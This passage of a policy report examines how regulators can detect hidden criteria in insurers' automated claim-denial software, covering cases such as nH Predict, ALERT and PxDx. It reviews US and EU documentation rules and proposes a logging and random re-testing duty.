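When few patients appeal, the share of appealed denials that are reversed is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low. Reviewing a sample of all denials is a much better way to measure wrongful denials because the result does not depend on who appeals. The Senate subcommittee cites a federal inspector general's study of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, which found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests in its sample met Medicare's coverage rules. The study covered many insurers and did not test nH Predict.

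### The cases by route

The table includes the drug-testing case and Allstate's filing because they came to light in ways that are rare among the better-known cases.

| Route | Case | What came to light | Strength of the evidence | Written account required at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | PxDx | Doctors rejected claims in batches after software compared codes | Internal documents and interviews; Cigna disputes the account | Reasons for denials |
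| Leak | ALERT's successor | A savings estimate and review targets | Internal documents; UnitedHealth says it complies with its settlement | State oversight of parity in Medicaid |
| Lawsuit | *Wit* | Financial influence on clinical guidelines, and false statements to Connecticut | Trial findings, with the judgment narrowed on appeal | Connecticut's comparison with the ASAM criteria |
| Lawsuit | *Lokken* | Little in public so far | Allegations, with discovery ordered | Coverage documents and denial notices |
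| Congressional inquiry backed by subpoena power | nH Predict and other insurers' tools | Denial rates by type of care, and internal minutes and emails | Company records, interpreted by the majority's staff | Overall denial rates |
| Regulator's investigation | ALERT | Visit counts that triggered review of therapy | Regulators' allegations, settled without an admission | Comparative analysis, but only from February 2021 |
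| Regulator's investigation | Drug testing | A rule that denied tests for patients with addiction diagnoses | EBSA confirmed the rule, and the company corrected its effects | Comparative analyses, requested after EBSA found the rule |
| Mandated filing | Allstate | Price changes for individual customers | Company data; the motive is an inference | The filing itself, before approval |

The routes overlap, and earlier disclosures gave later investigators more to ask for. STAT's reporting preceded the Senate inquiry, and the *Lokken* court cited the Senate's findings when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce older records. ProPublica used both court records and internal documents in its work on ALERT.

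None of the disclosures in the table originally came from a comparative analysis. That counts against the claim that written explanations reliably expose hidden criteria, but in several of these cases the duty to produce a comparative analysis had little chance to expose anything. ALERT came under investigation years before the duty existed, and Medicare Advantage plans are outside parity law. Connecticut's filing is better evidence against the claim, because the duty was in force and the company's answer was false.

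### Cases that never become public

These cases are not a representative sample of automated denial systems or of how regulators discover the systems' criteria. Journalists write about leaked documents, and courts publish opinions in lawsuits that people don't settle. Regulators often keep their work confidential. The Labor Department would not tell ProPublica why it began investigating ALERT or whether it had opened any new investigation of UnitedHealth.

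Corrections that follow a request for a comparative analysis are easy to miss because the public reports did not name most of the plans that agreed to changes. Some of those plans may have removed a hidden criterion that no newspaper reported, and others may have dropped a limit without learning why it existed.

Failures of documentation are also hard to see. The false Connecticut filing became public because patients sued over the guidelines and won access to internal records. If another insurer has filed an equally misleading comparison and nobody has sued or leaked its records, the filing will look like compliance. It is therefore impossible to tell from the known cases whether quiet corrections outnumber successful deceptions.

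Large companies are also overrepresented. Three of these systems belonged to UnitedHealth, which covers enough people to attract reporters and make a class action worthwhile. A small administrator's rule might harm a larger share of its patients but affect too few people to lead to either. The table can show that a route is possible, but the number of rows for each route doesn't measure how well it works.

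### Records that companies keep for themselves

Most of the evidence about the systems' purpose came from records that companies created to run their businesses. United Behavioral Health tracked lengths of stay to control spending, and CVS compared models to see how much each would save. These records were useful to outsiders because the companies needed the information themselves. A company that falsified its savings forecasts to mislead a regulator would also mislead the people who set its budget.

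Regulators could require insurers to keep such records whenever they change a denial rule or a model. The records might include forecasts of savings, alternatives the company rejected, denial rates in tests, targets for reviewers and the names of those who approved the change. In the examples from *Wit* and the Senate inquiry, a regulator would have learned more about the reasons for a decision from these records than from a list of clinical factors.

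A documentation rule that covered only committee minutes would probably have missed much of the evidence in *Wit*, because witnesses said that members rarely discussed money at meetings. The court instead relied on the committee's membership, the monthly reports its members received and their emails. Current federal guidance tells plans to be ready to supply the minutes that their comparative analyses rely on, so whoever writes an analysis can leave out minutes that would contradict it.

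Companies would also adapt to a broader duty. Managers might discuss savings by phone, or involve lawyers so they could claim the discussion was confidential. Some might stop running tests that could produce an embarrassing result, since a duty to keep records does not make a company create them. A forecast written only because the law requires one could become as carefully worded as a comparative analysis. Regulators would do better to demand records that insurers already need for budgeting, software testing and staff management, because the business would be harder to run without them.

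Regulators would learn little from such records about a proxy that a model had learned without anyone noticing, because no employee would have written an email about it. They would also need time to read the records. The Senate subcommittee had 280,000 pages from only three companies, and EBSA could not examine records on that scale for more than two million plans. It could instead ask each plan it investigates for a few specified documents and request more if those conflict with the plan's explanation.

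Requiring insurers to keep working records would probably do more to expose a savings target than requiring them to write a narrative, but regulators would have good reason to require both. Connecticut's filing became evidence of deception because the company had made a specific statement that its own consultant's report contradicted. In *Lokken*, the patients still have a contract claim because UnitedHealth wrote that clinical staff and physicians would decide their claims.

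## Whether newer AI rules make the documents checkable

Connecticut's regulator had a specific written statement from United Behavioral Health, but not the consultant's report that contradicted it. A checkable documentation duty would give the regulator both the company's account and a way to test it. Congress did not write parity law with software in mind, but several newer rules deal directly with software in coverage decisions or with the figures those decisions produce.

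### California's right to inspect

California's SB 1120 was enacted in September 2024 and took effect in January 2025. It applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers, and to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" they use to review medical necessity, so it covers fixed rules as well as trained models. *California SB 1120* (2024), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and bars it from relying "solely on a group dataset". Only a physician or another qualified health professional, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

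State regulators must also be able to inspect the software. The company's written policies must describe how it uses and oversees the software, and the company must file these policies with the state and give them to anyone who asks. It must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes. But SB 1120 does not require a company to disclose what a model predicts, the cutoff it uses or the reason for choosing that cutoff. The omission is curious because the law defines artificial intelligence as a system that can pursue "explicit or implicit objectives".

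In the earlier example, the insurer that ended coverage after 17 days could file an accurate policy that omits the number 17. It could argue that the software does not rely solely on group data because it uses each patient's diagnosis and age, even though the estimate comes from data on past patients. An inspector who asked for the cutoff could find it. But SB 1120 does not require companies to keep old versions of their software, so an inspector investigating last year's denials might see only this year's model.

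The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) mostly restates these duties. It adds that federal rules against discrimination by race, sex, age or disability also apply to such software. It does not explain how inspectors will test a tool, and it does not define the accuracy that the statute requires companies to improve. The definition matters because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing, as the software that predicted patients' costs did.

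SB 1120 reaches vendors more directly than parity law does, because a company that reviews care for a health plan must itself comply. The state can impose a penalty for each failure, though the paragraph on penalties for health plans mentions only the plan and sets no amount. A denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can ask what that person read before agreeing with the software. This check takes little effort and may be quite effective.

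SB 1120 would not have helped in the drug-testing case because the processor's clients were self-funded employer plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance regulation. SB 1120 may also not cover a rule that rejects a claim because two codes do not match, if the company does not treat the mismatch as a question of medical necessity.

California's regulator must check compliance during its periodic onsite surveys of health plans and discuss it in the resulting reports. No report on how a particular denial tool behaved under inspection appears to be public yet.

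### Medicare Advantage and unlisted criteria

The federal rules for Medicare Advantage come closer to banning hidden criteria. Under the regulations in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), an insurer may not deny basic benefits "based on coverage criteria not specified" in those regulations. It may write its own criteria only where Medicare's do not settle the question, and it must publish them with a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and its rationale.

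If the insurer's criteria supplement a general Medicare provision, the insurer must also explain how the criteria's clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed care. Parity law accepts cost savings as a factor, but they cannot meet this test. A Medicare Advantage insurer that secretly applied the same cost-saving criterion to psychiatric and surgical stays could still be breaking the Medicare rules.

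The difficulty is deciding whether a prediction counts as a criterion. CMS addressed this in a February 2024 memo answering insurers' questions. CMS wrote that an algorithm would not comply if it determined coverage "based on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history", as quoted in *CMS Addresses Use of AI in Medicare Advantage Plans*, a notice from AAMC, the association of US medical schools. *CMS clarifies Medicare Advantage organizations’ use of AI and algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that software may predict the length of a stay, but the insurer must assess the patient's condition before giving notice that coverage will end.

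An insurer that stopped paying on day 17 without assessing the patient would clearly violate this rule. But the prediction could still affect when the assessment happens. If reviewers assess one patient on day 16 and another on day 20 because the software predicted different stays, the first patient could be denied coverage four days sooner. The prediction would not appear in the published clinical criteria, which could be identical for both patients.

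The rules also do not require a log of what the software recommended, and recent changes have not added one. The Biden administration had proposed a rule against discrimination by Medicare Advantage insurers that use AI, but CMS left it out of a rule finalized in April 2025, according to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. CMS acknowledged "broad interest in regulation of AI" and said it would keep considering the matter, the American Society of Hematology reported. A year later, CMS finalized another Medicare Advantage rule, which eased documentation and reporting obligations, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026).

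### The first published denial rates

A separate federal rule, finalized in 2024, covers prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Since January 2026, insurers have had to give a specific reason when they deny a request for anything other than a drug. The reason should let a clinician understand the denial and know how to resubmit or appeal, according to a consultancy's summary, McDermott+'s *CMS Releases Advancing Interoperability and Improving Prior Authorization Processes Final Rule* (2024).

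That should make denials easier to contest, but it will not necessarily show how they came about. An insurer could give a specific and possibly true reason, such as "The notes do not show that outpatient treatment failed," and the clinician would still not learn that a reviewer opened the file because the patient had passed 21 visits.

The same rule makes insurers publish their denial rates every year, starting with figures for 2025. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the health policy research organization KFF collected the first year's figures from 14 large insurers covering about 71 million people.

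| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Lowest and highest insurer, standard requests | Appealed standard denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | Elevance 5%, UnitedHealth 17% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | L.A. Care 2%, Independence 23% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov | 18% | 16% | GuideWell 3%, Centene 25% | 43% |

The median response time for a standard request was about a day in all three markets. That is quick, but the median doesn't show whether requests were reviewed carefully or decided in bulk, or how much longer the slower half took.

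These are the first results from any of the newer rules, and they cannot be used to test parity. Each insurer reports one rate for all medical services combined, so nobody can compare psychiatric stays with surgical ones. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year, 5,000 of them for mental health care, and denies 12 percent of each kind. If it doubles its denials of mental health care to 24 percent, its published rate rises only from 12 to 12.6 percent. UnitedHealthcare's rising denials of nursing facility care did not show up in its overall rate for the same reason.

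Insurers also do not have to publish the number of requests behind a percentage. In an earlier study of Medicare Advantage, KFF found that insurers that received more requests per member tended to deny a smaller share of them, so their denials per member were similar. For example, suppose two insurers have 100,000 members each. One receives 50,000 requests and denies 5 percent, while the other receives 12,500 and denies 20 percent. Both issue 2,500 denials, but the first insurer's denial rate is a quarter of the second's.

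Even the published rates can be hard to reconcile. In April, KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) reported that UnitedHealthcare's website listed a 95 percent approval rate for Medicare Advantage. KFF's August analysis found that UnitedHealth denied 17 percent of standard requests in that market. The two figures may cover different requests or combine the company's contracts differently, but an outsider would need the counts to find out. KFF could not find the HealthCare.gov figures for CVS.

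The high reversal rates are hard to interpret for the same reasons as the 90 percent figure in *Lokken*. The gap between markets may reflect a difference in the appeals process. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more closely at the first appeal. If so, the prospect of outside review affects insurers' decisions before that review takes place.

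CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, a template for insurers, now bars them from posting the figures where ordinary website visitors cannot find them. It "highly" recommends counts but does not require them. CMS (2026) proposed in April to require counts, and to add figures for drugs and for denials that insurers upheld on appeal. KFF notes that the proposal does not include a breakdown by service. CMS finalized some of the proposal's technical standards in August, according to *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule*, a notice from the health data association WEDI. But CMS's *Prior Authorization API* page, updated in late September, still described the reporting changes as proposed.

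Massachusetts shows how data broken down by service can help a state restrict prior authorization. In 2025 the state ordered insurers to submit detailed figures, including counts, for each category of service, and it published an analysis in 2026. It then banned prior authorization for a range of in-network services, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. Some of these had been among the services with the most requests and high approval rates. The data did not reveal why insurers had required approval, but they allowed the state to conclude, without a narrative explanation, that the requirement accomplished little.

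Iowa passed a law in 2025 that requires insurers to send the state prior authorization data every year for publication. Neither state's approach, as KFF describes it, singles out decisions made with AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. That count would depend heavily on how such decisions are defined. CVS told the Senate that its automated tools could not issue final denials, so it might truthfully report zero denials by software, even though software had chosen which requests to scrutinize.

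None of these figures include private employers' self-funded plans, which cover most workers with job-based insurance. KFF found no public prior authorization data for these plans. They are a large part of what EBSA oversees, so the newer reporting rules largely leave out the area where the parity record is weakest.

### What state examiners can ask

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are US insurance regulators, drafts model rules that each state can adopt. Under its 2023 model bulletin on AI, regulators expect insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI systems and may ask to see it. Like a comparative analysis, such a program can be orderly and complete without describing what any one system does.

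The association has since developed a set of questions for examiners, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, a law firm's summary, its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it manages the risks, details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. Examiners use the supplement under powers they already have. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* points out that it is not a law, a rating or a certification.

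Twelve states began testing the questions in March 2026. Most chose between one and ten insurers, and examiners planned to start with the general questions about AI use before asking more detailed ones, according to NAIC (2026) minutes from June. This order makes sense for a regulator that does not know what software a company has, but an examination could end before anyone asks about a cutoff. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* later reported that the NAIC was expanding the pilot to machine learning. The expansion is relevant to coverage denials because length-of-stay predictors are usually machine-learning models.

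Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticized the pilot before it started. Some states may have required insurers to take part. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advice from the law firm Foley & Lardner, says states planned to use their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential. Confidentiality should make insurers more forthcoming, but the public is unlikely to learn what examiners found about any insurer.

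The pilot was due to run through September, and NAIC minutes from August list the fall meeting as the target for adopting a final version. NAIC (2026) materials from the end of August describe written feedback from participants and plans for two rounds of public comment. Feedback on the questions can help revise them, but it does not show that the questions uncovered a hidden criterion.

### A European law about pricing

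Among documentation rules, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to state a system's objective. Developers of systems it classifies as high-risk must prepare technical documentation that explains the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimize. A developer that trained a model to predict spending would have to say so there.

The Act's high-risk list includes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which means AI used to decide whether to offer a person a policy and what to charge for it. As worded, this entry does not cover software that denies claims for a private insurer. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to grant or withdraw essential public benefits, including health care services. The Act could therefore cover a denial by a public health program, but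 probably not the same denial by a private insurer unless the insurer's software also assessed risk or set prices.

The duties for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The Act therefore offers useful wording for a documentation rule, but there is no record yet of how companies respond to it.

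### Five questions for each rule

In the table, an asterisk marks a weakness that a rule shares with parity law.

| Rule | Must the company state the objective and cutoff? | Must it supply outcome data? | Can the regulator inspect or test the system? | Does the duty reach the vendor? | What follows a missing or false account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity law | Cutoff if it defines a factor; not the objective | Evidence of operation, but no set measures | EBSA can subpoena records | No, the plan is responsible | EBSA cannot fine; CMS can fine public employer plans |
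| SB 1120 | Neither* | Internal reviews, with no duty to submit results* | Inspection, with no set method of testing | Yes | A penalty for each failure, with no set amount |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | Published criteria and rationale, but not a model's target or cutoff* | Not under these rules* | General Medicare audits | Through the insurer* | General Medicare sanctions |
| Federal prior authorization rule | A reason for each denial, but neither objective nor cutoff* | Annual rates for all services combined* | General oversight of each program | Through the insurer or state program* | Each program's general sanctions |
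| NAIC bulletin and supplement | If an examiner asks* | If an examiner asks* | Yes, under state examination powers | Mainly through the insurer* | Existing state law |
| EU AI Act, for health insurance pricing | The objective, but not expressly the cutoff | Test results and later monitoring | Yes, including access to data | Yes, the developer writes the documentation | Fines, including for misleading information |

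Together, these rules contain nearly every part of a checkable duty, but no single US rule combines them. California can inspect software without first obtaining a statement of its objective. Medicare Advantage rules ban unlisted criteria but do not require the logs needed to check whether an insurer used one.

### One denial rule under a checkable duty

Suppose a vendor's software decides when to review patients in residential treatment. The insurer says in its written account that a physician reviews each stay on the day it is predicted to end. In March the vendor adds a setting that moves the review three days earlier at any facility charging more than $1,000 a day, but nobody updates the account.

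A checkable duty would require the vendor to create a dated record before using a new version of its software. The record would identify what the model predicts, the data used to train it, every cutoff and override, and the person who approved the change. It would also include the savings forecast and test results the company used to make its decision. The vendor would keep a working copy of the software and send the regulator a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The regulator could then verify the copy without storing it.

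The insurer would log each decision as it happened, recording the information the software read, the software's version and output, the date of review, the reviewer's decision and the reason given to the patient. The log would have to include stays that nobody reviewed, since the hidden rule determines which patients' care is reviewed.

At the end of the year, the regulator would pick 300 of the insurer's 6,000 denials at random. It would run the original information for each one through the archived software and compare the output with the log. If the two differed, the archived copy might not be the system the insurer had used, or the log might be wrong.

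Suppose they agree in all 300 cases. The regulator then compares the log with the written account. In 40 cases, the review took place three days before the predicted stay ended, and all 40 patients were in facilities charging more than $1,000 a day. The written account is false, and the regulator has found the hidden criterion without an admission from the company.

A random sample of 300 denials will usually include at least one affected by a given rule, if the rule affects a fair number of patients. If a rule affects a share *p* of denials, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 cases, that chance is about 5 percent for a rule that affects 1 percent of denials, but 74 percent for a rule that affects one in a thousand, so the regulator would also need to sample rare diagnoses and small groups separately.

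Because the account conflicts with the log, the regulator would then presume that the undisclosed setting caused those 40 denials unless the insurer could show otherwise. The insurer might show that 12 of the patients had already arranged to leave on the day coverage ended, so the early review made no difference to them. It would have to reopen the other 28 cases. If the sample is typical, about 560 of the year's 6,000 denials have the same problem, and the insurer could find them by searching the log.

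The presumption matters because it shifts the burden of delay to the insurer. When a plan gave EBSA an inadequate answer, the agency wrote again and the limit usually stayed in place. Under the presumption, an insurer that could not explain the conflict or produce the log would have to start reopening claims. The presumption has to be rebuttable because some conflicts will be clerical errors or exceptions made in the patient's favor.

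The regulator would also run the procedure on medical stays. If the $1,000 setting applied only to mental health facilities, the insurer would probably have a parity problem. If it applied equally to medical facilities, the insurer would still have given a false account. A duty of this kind penalizes the misdescription but does not settle whether insurers may use cost.

Re-running cases would not expose a learned proxy, because the system would produce the same output each time and that output might not contradict the account. To detect a proxy, the regulator would still need paired test requests and chart reviews. A language model may give different answers to the same request, in which case the regulator would need to run it repeatedly and compare rates.

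### Objections

Insurers and vendors would object that their models are trade secrets. A competitor could learn something from a full specification, and a clinic that knew the exact cutoff could word its requests to avoid review. These risks are reasons to limit who sees the software, but not to exempt it from inspection. Examiners could test the archived copy in confidence and publish only whether it matched the written account, although researchers and patients could not then check the regulator's work. The argument for confidentiality does not extend to coverage criteria, because patients need them to appeal and Medicare Advantage insurers already have to publish the ones they write themselves.

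Privacy is a more serious concern for mental health care, where the log would contain diagnoses and clinical notes. Someone with an unusual condition in a small county could sometimes be identified even with names removed. The regulator could run its tests on the insurer's premises or in a secure system and take away only the results. Testing on the insurer's computers brings back the risk that the insurer substitutes a different answer, which is one reason to verify the software's fingerprint first.

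Keeping logs and old versions would cost money, but much of the log will soon exist anyway. From January 2027, the federal prior authorization rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to give patients electronic access to each request, its status, the reason for any denial and the supporting documents. Insurers must keep the information available for at least a year after the last change, according to the eCFR. Adding the software version and its output should be a small step for those companies. The burden would be larger for small administrators of employer plans, which the rule does not cover, though a shared vendor record would spread the cost.

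A higher cost could lead some employers to drop mental health coverage and some insurers to replace software with reviewers who follow an unwritten rule. The duty should therefore apply to the denial rule whether a person or a program carries it out, as parity law does.

Staffing is probably the hardest practical problem. EBSA could not re-run cases for more than two million plans, but it could test the main vendors, since one system may serve hundreds of plans. A computer could do most of the work of comparing 300 outputs. Chart review takes longer, but reviewing 100 charts at an hour each would take clinicians 100 hours, compared with more than 2,100 for the drug-testing case. The regulator would still need people who can run archived software and tell a real discrepancy from a false alarm, and most agencies would have to hire them.

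Companies would also learn to satisfy whatever the regulator measured. An insurer could cut its published denial rate by requiring approval for thousands of routine services and approving them all, which would burden clinicians without helping patients. Reporting denials per member and by service would make this easier to spot. Random sampling is harder to game than a fixed metric, because a company can't know in advance which decisions the regulator will re-run. But even a complete log omits the requests that clinicians never make, so the regulator would also need evidence from outside the insurer, such as surveys of clinicians.
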